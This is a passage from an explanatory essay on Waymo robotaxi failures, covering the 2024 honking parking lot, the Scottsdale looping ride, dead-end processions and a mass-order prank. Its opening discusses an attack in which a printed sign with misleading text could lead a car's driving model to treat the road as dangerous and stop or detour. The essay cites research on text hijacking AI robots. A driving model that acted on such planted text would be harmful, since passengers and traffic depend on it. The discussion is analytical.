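A false warning seems more likely to work. If a sign caused the model to classify the road ahead as dangerous, the car might stop, turn round or take a detour. All of these can be legal and free of collisions, so it is not obvious why the validation layer would reject them. Waymo wants its cars to respond this way to a burning vehicle. The trick would then be another form of semantic denial of service, like the cardboard boxes that stopped Apollo's planner, but done with a printed sheet.

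Whether it would work depends on details that Waymo has not published, such as how much weight the system gives the model's hints. Neither of the company's two accounts discusses misleading written instructions. The fine-tuning might help, but Burbano and colleagues warn that such training does not by itself remove the weakness. They did not test models trained specially for driving. UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the research, *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), says only that self-driving cars "may be vulnerable", which fits the evidence.

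The researchers' method also assumes that the attacker knows the developer's prompt and can query the model, but outsiders don't know Waymo's prompt and can't query its model. They could design a sign using a public version of Gemini, but it might not work on the car. Stickers designed on substitute models mostly failed on the four commercial cars, though those stickers relied on patterns tuned to particular networks. A plain sentence might transfer better, because any model that can read text could interpret it.

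Remote staff would probably recognise the trick if the car requested help and showed them the sign. But a car requests help when its software has low confidence, and a model that treated the sign as genuine might not trigger a request.

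## The cars that honked at each other in a San Francisco parking lot

In the summer of 2024, empty Waymo cars repeatedly honked at one another before dawn in a San Francisco parking lot, without anyone tricking them into it. Waymo traced the noise to a safety feature that sounds the horn when another vehicle reverses towards the car. The feature had worked on city streets for months, but it misfired in the lot, where nearly every other vehicle was also a Waymo. The company needed several attempts to stop the honking.

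### Three weeks of horns

According to The Verge's *A nightly Waymo robotaxi parking lot honkfest is waking San Francisco neighbors*, Waymo took over part of the lot, near Second and Harrison streets, on 28 July 2024 and later the rest. Its cars waited there between rides. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* also dates the start of the honking to 28 July.

The neighbours had been pleased at first. Randol White, who lived next to the lot, preferred the cars to the sometimes rowdy crowds that used to park there for baseball games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*. Another neighbour, Christopher Cherry, had expected more security and quiet, but he said in NBC Bay Area's *San Francisco neighbors say repeated Waymo honking is keeping them up* that there were a couple of honks at first and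 the noise got worse as more cars arrived. The honking was most intense around 4 a.m. and at the evening rush hour.

Sophia Tung, a software engineer on the 13th floor, noticed that much of the noise came around 2 a.m., when cars left, and again around 4:30, when they returned. It could last up to an hour. Russell Pofsky, another nearby resident, described a honk "like every four seconds" in a New York Times report that World Culture Pictorial quotes. In ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024), he said he had woken up more often in two weeks than in the previous 20 years.

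White was most frustrated that the cars had no drivers he could go down and talk to, which he compared to "yelling into the void". He had also contacted Waymo, but had not heard back by the time he spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Tung pointed a webcam at the lot and, from 5 August, streamed it round the clock with relaxing music. She and other residents later told NBC Bay Area that Waymo responded only after the livestreams and the news coverage.

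Waymo first commented publicly on Saturday 10 August, saying that its vehicles "may briefly honk" in its parking lots in some situations, and that it had identified the cause and was working on a fix. White objected to the word "briefly". On Tuesday 13 August a spokesperson, Chris Bonelli, explained the cause and announced a software update. The following Monday, Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, joined Tung's livestream to apologise and answer her questions.

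### A warning meant for distracted drivers

Bonelli said Waymo had recently added a feature to prevent low-speed collisions, which made a car honk if another one got too close while reversing towards it. IoT World Today's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Get Software Update, Silences Honking* quotes him saying that it worked well in the city, but that Waymo "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots". Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024) dates the feature to January, about six months before the cars moved into the lot.

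Years earlier, Waymo's *Sounds of the self-driving car* (2016) described teaching test cars to give two short, quiet pips when a vehicle slowly reversed towards them, and one long honk when the danger was more urgent. At first the horn sounded only inside the car, while test drivers noted whether each honk was appropriate. According to the page, the cars needed to honk because human drivers are not always fully aware of their surroundings, whereas Waymo designed its cars to see in every direction without being distracted.

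This makes sense on a street. Cruise's *To Honk or Not to Honk, That is the Question* (2023) reports that in 7 of the 36 collisions in Cruise's first million driverless miles, another driver backed into the car. Cruise gave its cars a similar warning in August 2022 and claimed a fivefold drop in the collisions that honking could prevent. Its fleet of more than 200 cars honked about six times a day in total, or roughly once a month per car. One honk every four seconds, Pofsky's estimate, adds up to 900 an hour, as many as Cruise's whole fleet made in 150 days. Pofsky was tired when he gave that estimate, and Cruise's software was different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a parking lot is a very different setting for such a rule.

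On the street, a robotaxi rarely meets a vehicle reversing towards it, and both cars usually drive away afterwards. In the lot, Waymos kept backing into spaces close to other Waymos, which appeared to make the other cars honk. The honk was meant to alert a distracted driver, but almost every car there was driving itself and already tracking its surroundings in every direction. The noise was also harder to ignore than on the street because the same residents heard every honk.

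Honking should increase faster than the number of cars, because a reversing car has more neighbours in a fuller lot. In an invented example, each returning car makes two reversing moves, and each move has a 1-in-200 chance of making any given car already there honk. Forty cars arriving one after another would produce about eight honks, but 80 would produce about 32, because doubling the number of cars roughly quadruples the number of pairs that can get in each other's way.

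This fits Cherry's account of how the noise grew but doesn't explain how long it lasted. At one honk every four seconds, 32 honks would take about two minutes. For the honking to last much longer, the cars would have had to reverse more often, honk several times at each move, or react to one another in ways that prolonged it.

### Whether the cars were answering each other

Some accounts suggest that one honk led to another. *Honking in parking lots at night*, from heise online, describes "chain reactions" in the lot. For the sound itself to create a loop, a car that heard a horn would have to do something that made the first car honk again.

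Plocek (2026), in *Honking at Waymos*, assumes that the cars register horns because "Waymos are programmed to honk at each other", but that doesn't follow. Another vehicle's position and movement trigger the feature, and the car can measure both with its cameras, lidar and radar, so a car without microphones could obey the same rule.

Waymo's cars do have external microphones, but the company describes other uses for them. Waymo's account of its newest sensors (2026) mentions approaching emergency vehicles and railroad crossings, and *Cameras inside the car*, its help page for riders, mentions sirens. *Detecting and responding to sounds for autonomous vehicles* (Silver and Taylor, 2021), a patent that Waymo owns, covers more sounds. It describes software that classifies a sound and then looks for other evidence of its source, such as a crossing gate or a flashing light for a train whistle.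 If the evidence raises the software's confidence enough, the car continues to respond. The patent's claims name train whistles, railroad bells, the beeps of reversing vehicles and the chirps of pedestrian crossings, but not car horns. The patent also doesn't establish what Waymo has installed in its cars.

In 2016, when Waymo was still a project within Google, Traffic Technology Today reported that its cars would "ultimately" hear and respond to other vehicles' horns. No public evidence shows that they could do so by 2024, although Waymo has not ruled it out. Most likely, each car in the lot was responding to another car's movement, not its horn, and its own honk had no effect on the other car.

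The Star's *Her livestream of honking robotaxis got Waymo to fix them* (2024) reports that, more than three weeks after the stream helped stop the honking, thousands of people a day still visited it to watch the cars manoeuvre. This gives some support to this reading, because the cars evidently didn't need the horns to keep moving, though nobody has published a count of their movements before and after the fixes.

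The cars' movements could still have set each other off. Tung noticed that the honking escalated when cars bunched up in the lot or when the queue for it extended into the street. The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* describes one such queue, in which a car reversed towards those waiting behind it. The next car honked and backed up, which made the car behind it do the same, and so on down the line. Each car could detect the reversing car ahead with its ordinary sensors, so they could all have backed up in the same way without horns.

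In a queue of six cars, this sequence would produce five honks and then end, because no car is waiting behind the last one. It would become a loop if the first car rolled forward again and reversed once more because the entrance was still blocked. The reports don't say whether this happened, but such repeated manoeuvres would help explain how the noise in the lot could last for an hour.

Human drivers would probably have ended the chain reaction at the first two cars. The second driver would have honked and stayed put, and the first would have heard the horn and braked. Here each car backed away from the one in front. Backing away from a careless human driver is often sensible, but if every car in the line does this, they all keep reversing.

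### What the fixes moved elsewhere

The honking moved twice before it stopped. The table gives the order of events in August 2024.

| Date | Where the cars honked | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 August | In the lot | First software update |
| Night of 13 August | In a cul-de-sac beside the lot | Second update, and a ban on entering the cul-de-sac |
| Weekend of 17–18 August | In a queue on the street | A further update, announced on 19 August |

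On the first night after the initial update, several cars missed the lot and drove into the cul-de-sac next to Tung's building, where they blocked each other and began to honk. A resident filmed six of them apparently stuck there. According to Newser, Waymo said that its repair stopped the honking in the lot but led to this jam. The reports don't explain how a change to the horn could make a car miss an entrance. The update may have changed other things too, perhaps how the cars handled the lot. Tung told The Verge that Waymo quickly "disabled the cul de sac completely" and held an ice cream social for the residents.

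After a couple of quiet days, the queue on the street set the horns off again. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* dates this to 4 a.m. on Saturday. The day before Nihalani's Monday interview, The Verge reported that it happened "early this morning", which would mean Sunday. The cars may have honked on both mornings. According to *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess* (Pena, 2024), Tung said there was no honking on Sunday night.

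Accounts also differ on the number of updates. Newser counted a second fix on Wednesday 14 August, whereas Mogg, writing for Digital Trends, called the one announced the following Monday the second. *The Waymo robotaxi honking problem has been resolved (for real this time)* also describes the Monday patch as new. Together, the dates suggest three software updates as well as the closure of the cul-de-sac, though NewsNation says only that there were at least two.

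The last fix appears to have held at this lot. When the footage circulated again in 2026, IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces* cautioned that it dated from 2024. However, a columnist wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) that the cars "honk like geese" at night, but gave no place or date. She also described complaints in Santa Monica about beeping and humming as Waymos pulled into charging stations. The beeping could come from reversing alarms, so those complaints are not good evidence that the old fault has returned.

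### The missing condition

A person in charge of the lot would know that a horn is for getting someone's attention, and that at 4 a.m. the only people it could reach were trying to sleep. She would not need to be told again when the cars moved to the cul-de-sac or the street. Waymo's fixes did not carry over so easily, as one would expect from shallow understanding.

An engineer could reply that the rule should have applied only when the other car had a human driver. Waymo told residents that each car had treated its neighbour as if a person were driving it. Pena reports that the company would love a feature that identifies other Waymo vehicles, so the cars evidently could not make that distinction in August 2024. The first fix probably relied on location instead. The Verge describes the cars waiting on the road as seemingly free of restrictions that applied in the lot. A rule that silences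 horns inside a boundary would fail as soon as the cars gathered outside it, which happened on both occasions.

The later trouble supports the engineer's view more than it first appears to. Checking whether the other car was a Waymo would have covered the lot, the cul-de-sac and the queue, without the software having to model what a horn is for. Waymo already had much of the information for that check, since its own dispatch system had sent the cars there. The horn problem looks like an unhandled input that Waymo at first patched with too narrow a condition.

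Even the better condition would fail in some cases. A Waymo with a member of the roadside team at the wheel has a driver who might need the warning, while a robotaxi from another company may have nobody inside. The decision to honk should depend on whether anyone can hear the horn and act on it, and whether that is worth the noise. Designers can anticipate some of this. Cruise had written a year earlier that even a friendly beep may sound unfriendly in a quiet neighbourhood at two in the morning. But when it listed the factors for deciding when to honk, it included the type of road user, its distance and its speed, and didn't mention the hour or an empty driver's seat.

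Changing the horn would not by itself fix the missed entrance or the chain of reversing cars, which were faults in how the cars moved. The neighbours noticed the reversing largely because it was loud. Nihalani said that the cars would no longer honk at one another, but it is unclear from the reports whether they also stopped backing down the street one after another or kept doing it without honking.

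## The passenger in the circling car

Unlike the empty Waymos that honked at one another in San Francisco, the Waymo that circled a car park in Scottsdale, Arizona, on Monday 9 December 2024 had a passenger inside. It went round about eight times. Waymo says it has fixed the problem but has not explained it. Software can get stuck in a loop like this simply because it keeps no record of its last attempt. Many people take endless repetition as a sign of mindlessness. That idea owes much to a story about a wasp, but the story is only partly true.

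### Eight loops in Scottsdale

Mike Johns, an artificial intelligence consultant from the Los Angeles area, was on his way to Phoenix Sky Harbor airport to fly home. Lake (2025) reports in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* that he had taken one very short Waymo ride before and wanted to try the service again. When the car began to circle, he suspected a friend of pranking him. By the fourth loop he was getting dizzy because the circle was so small, according to Bacon in *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*.

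A support agent called Johns through the car's speakers because she had received a notification that the car "might be experiencing some routing issue". She asked him to open the Waymo app. Johns wanted her to take over the car herself and told her she didn't need his phone. "I don't have an option to control the car," she replied, according to NBC News' *Waymo driverless robotaxi sends airport passenger spinning in circles*. She added she was trying to pull it over, and two screens in the car showed that it was pausing the ride and "finding a spot".

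Waymo said the delay lasted just over five minutes, and it did not charge for the trip. Johns estimated five to seven minutes. Eight loops in five minutes is about 40 seconds per loop.

### Which account to believe

Johns caught his flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025) first reported that he had missed it, and corrected this the next day. Johns' LinkedIn post had originally said "now missed my flight", but he later changed it to say that he almost missed it. His spokesperson confirmed that he made the flight, according to Ars Technica's *I'm getting dizzy*.

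Sources disagree about where the loop happened, but Scottsdale is the best-supported location. Waymo told Ars Technica that it happened near the pickup point, which rules out the airport if Johns was travelling there from Scottsdale. The local broadcaster ABC15's *Waymo passenger gets stuck in a roundabout on way to Sky Harbor* also places it in Scottsdale, and adds that the car was circling a roundabout inside the car park. Fox LA's *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles* places the loop in the airport's own car park, while Lake mentions a Hertz car park without naming a town. A computer-generated summary, OECD's *AI-Driven Taxi Malfunctions, Traps Passenger in Los Angeles* (2025), places it in Los Angeles and calls the passenger Mike Jones.

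Accounts also differ on what ended the loop. KTRK's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025) reports that Johns figured out a fix himself, but does not describe it. Waymo credited its support team in an email to Fox Business (*Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot*). It was a little more guarded with Ars Technica, saying that its agent "did help initiate maneuvers that helped resolve the issue".

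Johns's video supports Waymo's version. As The Autopian points out, the car stops seconds after he asks the agent to stop it. The agent said she couldn't control the car, which is compatible with this because she could probably still send it a request to pull over. The driving system then carried out the request, much as it acts on advice from remote assistance. Johns may still have done something in the app before the car set off again.

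### What the passenger could have pressed

Johns had a way to stop the car. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, a help page for riders, they could tap a "Pull over" button in the app or on the passenger screen to have the car find a safe place to stop. They could also call support from either place. The page prohibited using any other controls except the windows, which ruled out jumping into the driver's seat, as Johns told KTRK he had considered doing if the car reached a tenth loop.

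His spokesperson told Ars Technica that he "was not immediately aware" of the button and was already talking to the agent before he had a chance to use it. The Autopian suspects that the agent was trying to direct him to it when she asked him to open the app, and argues that he was never really trapped. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but a passenger can't use a button he doesn't know about, and this one would have ended his ride without getting him to the airport. A later version of Waymo's help page lists the on-screen option under cabin preferences, where a dizzy passenger might not think to look.

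### What Waymo disclosed

Waymo called the incident a "looping event" and said a regularly scheduled software update had later addressed it. Waymo did not answer when Ars Technica asked whether the update corrected the routing only at that location or fixed a more general problem that could affect rides elsewhere. According to his spokesperson, Johns never received an explanation of the cause, though Waymo said it had left him a voicemail.

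Waymo has been more open about other faults. Waymo (2024) explained that two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck because they wrongly predicted how it would move, as the pickup and the vehicle towing it persistently pointed in different directions. The company also said when it began installing the fix. Outsiders can use this explanation to work out which other vehicles might cause the same mistake. For the Scottsdale loop, the only explanation is the agent's phrase "routing issue", which she was reading or repeating from a notification.

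KTRK reports that Johns suspected the layout had confused the car. A second case makes this a little more plausible. Gizmodo's *LA Man Says He Almost Missed His Flight* cites a December 2024 report of an empty Waymo that circled an Arizona roundabout at least 37 times. Both cars may have had trouble leaving a circular road, but no published evidence connects the two faults.

### How a car can keep choosing the same exit

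An invented example shows how such a loop can arise. It does not describe Waymo's software. A car in a car park comes to a fork, where one lane leads to exit A and the other to exit B. The software estimates that leaving by A will take 30 seconds and by B 90 seconds, so it picks A. The map shows A as open, but someone has hung a chain across it, out of sight of the fork. The car reaches the chain, cannot pass, and follows the lane round to the fork, arriving 40 seconds after it left.

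If the software kept no record of the attempt, it makes its second decision with exactly the same inputs as the first. It compares 30 with 90 and picks A again. A program that always makes the same choice in the same state will repeat it forever if it leads back to that state. The same lack of memory could keep a car inside the salt circle.

Now suppose the software counts its failed visits to each exit and adds 40 seconds to that exit's estimated time for every failure, because each failed visit has taken that long so far. The table compares the two versions. Exit B always takes 90 seconds.

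| Arrival at the fork | Cost of A, no count | Choice | Cost of A, with count | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | A | 30 | A |
| Second | 30 | A | 70 | A |
| Third | 30 | A | 110 | B |
| Eighth | 30 | A | Already gone | |

With the count, the car leaves on its third arrival, after wasting 80 seconds. The count works because it changes the software's state, even though the car is in the same place as before. A smaller addition would also free the car, but later. At 25 seconds per failure, the car would need three loops before A counted as slower than B.

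Engineers could instead have the car mark exit A as closed, which would save a loop. But the software would first have to identify the exit as the problem. Counting loops works even if the cause is something else, such as a wrong estimate of the car's position, because the software only has to detect that the last attempt ended where it began.

Counting alone fails when both exits are blocked, because their penalties rise together and the car alternates between them. The car therefore also needs a limit on the count, after which it stops and asks for help. If the limit is too low, it will interrupt cars that have a good reason to circle, such as one going round the block until a space opens at a crowded pickup point. The software could allow for this by applying a strict limit only when a passenger is on board and the car is getting no closer to the destination.

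The example fits the phrase "routing issue", but so would several other faults. The router might have repeatedly chosen a turn that the planner rejected, or the map might have shown a connection that did not exist. Whatever the first fault was, the car also lacked a quick way to detect that it was repeating itself and do something different. Ars Technica's unanswered question matters because correcting the map of one car park would stop the loop only there, whereas a loop detector would shorten such incidents everywhere, even where the map was still wrong.

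### The wasp that never learns

A taxi driver would have noticed by the second loop, so the car's eight loops may suggest that it had no idea what it was doing. Philosophers and computer scientists have long drawn the same conclusion about Sphex, a genus of digger wasp. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the version of the wasp story they know to a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge.

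In Wooldridge's account, the wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. She does this every time the cricket is moved, on one occasion forty times, and never pulls it straight in. Wooldridge compared the routine to subroutines stored in a computer's memory.

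The wasp's loop has the same form as the one in the car park. Each time the experimenter moves the cricket, the wasp returns to an earlier step in her routine, and if nothing in her has changed, she repeats the same steps.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the passage one of his favourites and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. He considered it the complete opposite of what people feel themselves to be. In *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the wasp to express a worry about free will, that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously. He kept returning to the example for some 30 years, and other writers repeated it as established fact.

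Keijzer went back to the original observations of the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first described the test in 1879. Fabre repeated it forty times on one wasp without any change in her behaviour. But he also tried it on another colony of the same species, where after two or three attempts the wasps seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Wasps in a third place failed every time. Fabre treated the flexible wasps as exceptions, which suited his belief that God had fixed each species' instincts.

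Later researchers also got mixed results:

- George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American Sphex on several days. She went back to check four times on each of two days and seven times on the last, and then pulled the prey straight in.
- Gerard Baerends got up to twenty repetitions from a related wasp that hunts caterpillars before she changed her routine.
- Walter Teschner found that wasps of another species gave up the extra visit after three or four trials.
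- Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps in 1985, moving each one's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

Brockmann's test is the most systematic of these and gives some support to both sides. More than a third of her wasps never broke out of the loop, though she stopped at fifteen repetitions and some might have done so later. Wooldridge probably took the story from a 1931 book that described the Peckhams' flexible wasp in the same paragraph, but he didn't mention that wasp.

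The repetition may also have a purpose. Teschner saw some wasps use the trip inside to turn round so they could drag the prey in backwards. A wasp that skipped the trip would have to learn to turn outside the burrow. He also suggested that parasites might make a fresh inspection worthwhile. Brockmann thought re-entering the nest was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can easily get stuck on the way in.

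### What repetition is evidence of

Keijzer's history shows that Sphex is a poor example of a creature that repeats itself endlessly, but it doesn't refute the more general claim that a creature that did so would be mindless. Two philosophers whom Keijzer cites, Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, kept the wasp as an illustration for roughly this reason, though they knew researchers had questioned the example.

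The general claim also has problems. The car in the example escapes its loop because its software adds 40 to a number. It would pass the cricket test, but it understands exits and chains no better than before. Conversely, a person who couldn't form new memories might take the wrong turn over and over despite knowing what exits are for. Repetition is therefore much better evidence that a system keeps no usable record of its attempts than that it doesn't understand its goal.

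Johns also told Lake that the support agent seemed scripted, like a "fake human", because she did not answer when he asked whether Waymo would pay for his flight if he missed it. Waymo told Ars Technica that all its support staff are trained human operators. If so, a person following narrow instructions had seemed like a machine. Keijzer suggests that people automatically sort things into agents and mechanisms, and that the wasp stops seeming like an agent once an experimenter can control her completely. Rigid behaviour under pressure may also make a car or a call-centre worker seem less like an agent.

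A robotaxi system, including its staff and the passenger, needs some way to detect the repetition and act on it. In Scottsdale, Johns noticed by the second loop but didn't know how to stop the car, and the agent who could get it to stop first had to learn of the problem. Waymo tells riders that it monitors all its active cars, but it told Senator Markey that remote agents do not watch them continuously. Both can be true if software monitors the cars and alerts a person when something looks wrong, which would explain the agent's notification.

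Software may therefore have helped detect the loop, but according to public accounts, people ended it. No report gives the time of the notification, so it is unclear whether most of the five minutes passed before anyone at Waymo knew or while the agent was trying to get the car to stop. The car that circled at least 37 times was empty, so there was no passenger to report the problem.

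## Empty cars in dead-end streets

The Waymo that circled in Scottsdale could have broken out of its loops if it had kept a record of them. That would not have helped on Battleview Drive in Atlanta, where dozens of empty Waymos drove into a dead end one after another in spring 2026, turned round and left. Each car may have made the trip only once. The problem was the number of cars, and there was no reason for any single car to count the others. Residents of a San Francisco street saw a similar stream of cars in 2021, and a group of pranksters caused one on purpose in 2025.

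### Battleview Drive

Battleview Drive is a residential street in northwest Atlanta that ends in a cul-de-sac. The local broadcaster WSB-TV first reported the empty cars there. Residents said that they had first noticed the cars about two months earlier, but that large groups had appeared only in the last couple of weeks. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) carried the report on 15 May, so the first cars probably came in March and the large groups around the start of May.

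One neighbour estimated that 50 cars had come through between 6 and 7 the previous morning. A video makes that believable. Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back*, a retelling with some added details, describes a clip in which 13 Waymos pass in ten minutes, a rate of 78 an hour. Both figures may count visits rather than cars, since the white Jaguars look alike and a returning one could be counted again.

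Around mid-morning, the broadcaster's own reporter, Steve Gehlbach, found only one Waymo circling the area, with a person in the driver's seat. This doesn't contradict the residents, who said the cars usually came early, but it leaves their word and their videos as the evidence for the large groups. *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (Bernabe, 2026), from ABC News, describes footage of several Waymos going down the street, round the cul-de-sac and back up again.

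Parents worried about their pets and about children waiting for the school bus. They contacted Waymo, heard nothing, and then tried their city council member and the state's transportation department. After the broadcaster asked, Waymo said it had "already addressed this routing behavior". It also told FOX 5 Atlanta, for *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*, that its cars wait in certain busy areas to respond quickly to demand. Waymo did not explain the cause in either answer. There is no known published count from the street since then, so it is unclear whether the change held.

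### The sign in the road

Before Waymo responded, one resident put a plastic children's safety sign in the road. According to WSB-TV, the sign kept every Waymo out of the cul-de-sac, but at one point eight of them were stuck "trying to figure out how to turn around".

The sign meant to keep the cars out was probably just before the round end of the street. Artvoice places it at the entrance, but that makes it hard to explain how eight cars got in. Near the round end, the sign would have helped trap the cars by blocking the only place where they could turn in one sweep. They would have had to turn in the narrow part of the street while more cars arrived behind them.

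Like the boxes that stopped Apollo's planner, the sign was an ordinary object that a person would have dealt with in seconds. A taxi driver would have moved it to the verge or made a three-point turn, and any driver behind would have seen the trouble and stayed out. The report doesn't cover how the eight cars got free or how long it took.

Far fewer Waymos can also get stuck in a dead end. On 6 December 2025, three froze on a residential street in San Francisco, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third, coming the other way, had apparently stopped for them. The person who filmed them said the street was a dead end and the cars were blocking people from leaving. Three cars are not many for a street, so the planner was at fault there, whereas on Battleview Drive it had to handle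 a queue that should not have been there.

### 15th Avenue

San Francisco's 15th Avenue ends just north of Lake Street, at a gate to the Presidio, a large park. On 12 October 2021 the local station KPIX broadcast neighbours' complaints that Waymo cars kept driving to the end and turning round. One neighbour, Jennifer King, said up to 50 came on some days, "literally every five minutes". At that rate 50 cars would pass in a little over four hours, so they presumably came in bursts. The station's reporter saw some arrive very close together, according to SFist's *Why Are Waymo Cars Constantly Hitting Dead End on 15th Avenue* (2021).

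Early guesses were that the cars were practising three-point turns (SFist) or were confused (Broke-Ass Stuart's *Self-Driving Cars Getting Stuck In The Richmond*). *Why Waymo's cars keep hitting same SF dead-end street* (Crowe, 2021) reports that Waymo denied both explanations and also denied that its map was wrong. The company blamed the city's Slow Streets programme, which since April 2020 had discouraged through traffic on certain residential streets, including Lake Street, to make room for walking and cycling. Barriers kept through traffic off Lake Street on both sides of 15th Avenue, so any vehicle that came up the avenue, with or without a human driver, had to make a U-turn to get out.

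This explains why the cars turned round but not why so many of them went there. Crowe asked what they were doing in the area but had received no answer when he published. *Self-driving Waymo cars gather in a San Francisco neighborhood, confusing residents* (Pruitt-Young, 2021) cites a Verge report that the cars weren't carrying passengers. Another neighbour, Andrea Lewin, said the visits had been going on for six to eight weeks, which puts their start in the second half of August. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to selected riders late that month. That probably put more cars on the streets, but it doesn't explain why they went to this one.

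Four years later a resident complained about another dead end off Lake Street, at Second Avenue. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours*, quoting SFGATE, describes a cone with a home-made sign that banned Waymos from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. According to the sign, they came up to seven times an hour, with flashing lights and loud reversing alarms. It also asked human drivers to put the cones back after passing. Waymo then stopped allowing pickups and drop-offs there, though SFGATE could not determine whether the sign, the cones or a routine update was the reason.

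### How sensible trips add up to a procession

Taxi companies call driving without a passenger "deadheading." Some of it is unavoidable, because the next customer is rarely where the last one got out. Waymo's remark about waiting in busy areas suggests that the Atlanta cars were deadheading, but the rest of this explanation is inference.

Suppose 40 empty cars leave a depot at 6 a.m. and dispatch can send each to one of two waiting areas. Area A produces a ride every 6 minutes on average and area B one every 7. If dispatch considers each car alone, A is the better choice every time, so all 40 go there. But they have to share the rides, and the last one will wait about 240 minutes. If dispatch counts the cars it has already sent, the waits change with each decision:

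| Car | Expected wait in A | Expected wait in B | Sent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 minutes | 7 minutes | A |
| Second | 12 minutes | 7 minutes | B |
| Third | 12 minutes | 14 minutes | A |
| Fourth | 18 minutes | 14 minutes | B |

If this continues to the last car, 22 cars end up in A and 18 in B, and the longest wait falls to 132 minutes. Any large fleet must do some counting like this, or it would lose a lot of money. But it might still count too coarsely, for example by treating a whole district as one place.

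The router can bring the cars together again even if dispatch has spread them out well. Suppose 50 cars need to turn round within an hour, and using a particular cul-de-sac saves each one a minute. Given the same map and traffic, the router sends all of them there, saving 50 minutes in total. The street gets 100 passes, 50 in and 50 out, but these don't affect the route unless someone has programmed the router to count them. A limit of three empty cars an hour would send the fourth the longer way, losing the company one minute.

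On Battleview Drive the cars turned and left instead of waiting. This suggests that dispatch hadn't picked the cul-de-sac itself as a waiting place, unless it gave each car a new destination on arrival. One neighbour told WSB-TV that the same thing was happening in "almost every little cul-de-sac in our area", and Artvoice names nearby Fernleaf Circle and the private roads of a townhouse development. A single misplaced point on a map would probably have affected only one street. The most likely explanation is therefore that dispatch sent too many empty cars to the area and the router used dead ends too readily, but Waymo hasn't confirmed either part.

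The residents could have tested this with their cameras. If the same cars kept coming back, they were circling while they waited for a ride. If different cars came in from one direction on the main road and went back the same way, they were using the cul-de-sac to turn round. A loop detector inside each car would catch only the first pattern. To catch the second, the software would have to count visits to the street across the whole fleet.

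### Fifty orders for one street

Riley Walz, a software engineer in San Francisco, deliberately created such a crowd. At dusk one day in July 2025, about 50 people went to what he called the city's longest dead-end street and all ordered a Waymo at once. He made it public on 12 October. SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street in Prankster's DDoS Attack* (2025) tentatively places the street near the Presidio. Hoodline's *So-Called 'First Waymo DDoS' Attack Came from Same Tech Prankster* (2025), an article written with AI assistance, identifies it as Telegraph Hill Boulevard, near Coit Tower.

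Walz called it the first "Waymo DDOS", after distributed denial-of-service attacks, which come from many computers at once. Nobody got into the cars. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) quotes posts in which Walz wrote that the cars left after about ten minutes and charged a $5 no-show fee, and that Waymo "eventually" disabled all rides within two blocks until the morning. He didn't say what time the suspension began, but it must have lasted most of the night.

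The group placed 50 orders, which headlines reported as 50 cars. According to Carscoops, a Waymo spokesperson told Road & Track that the service automatically detects and limits rides to one area, and that this had kept more cars from arriving. Fewer than 50 may therefore have turned up. The group put two blocks out of service for a night, at a cost of at most $250 in fees.

Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*, presents the prank as a warning about cybersecurity. He quotes Louay Abdelkader of the software company QNX, who wants lawmakers to take digital protection as seriously as airbags. That is reasonable advice about attacks on a car's communications, but it has little to do with this case, because nobody broke into anything. As far as the reports show, 50 customers used the app in the normal way, and better encryption would not have stopped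 their orders. Waymo could raise the fee or cap the orders for one spot, but either rule would also affect honest customers.

Walz thought Waymo had handled the prank well, and compared it to the end of a big concert. The comparison is good because the orders look the same for the first ten minutes. A cap on cars prevents a jam in either case without anyone having to identify the prank, but it means real concertgoers have to walk a few blocks.

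Real crowds have caused Waymo more trouble than Walz did. After the Golden Gate Bridge fireworks in July 2026, dozens of its cars stalled in gridlock and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed (*Take me Waymo, I'm home*). Human drivers were also stuck, one of them for two hours, so faulty dispatch was not the only cause. The jam suggests that limiting new rides is not enough when the cars are already in the area and the roads out are closed.

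### What a human dispatcher would have asked

In a hypothetical version of the prank, the orders go to a woman taking calls at a small taxi firm that evening. The first order is routine. By the fifth from the same dead end, she asks whether there is a party and how many people need to get home. She sends two cars and tells the other callers to wait. The first driver finds a cheering crowd and nobody who wants a ride, and radios her. She cancels the remaining orders, having lost two drivers for a quarter of an hour.

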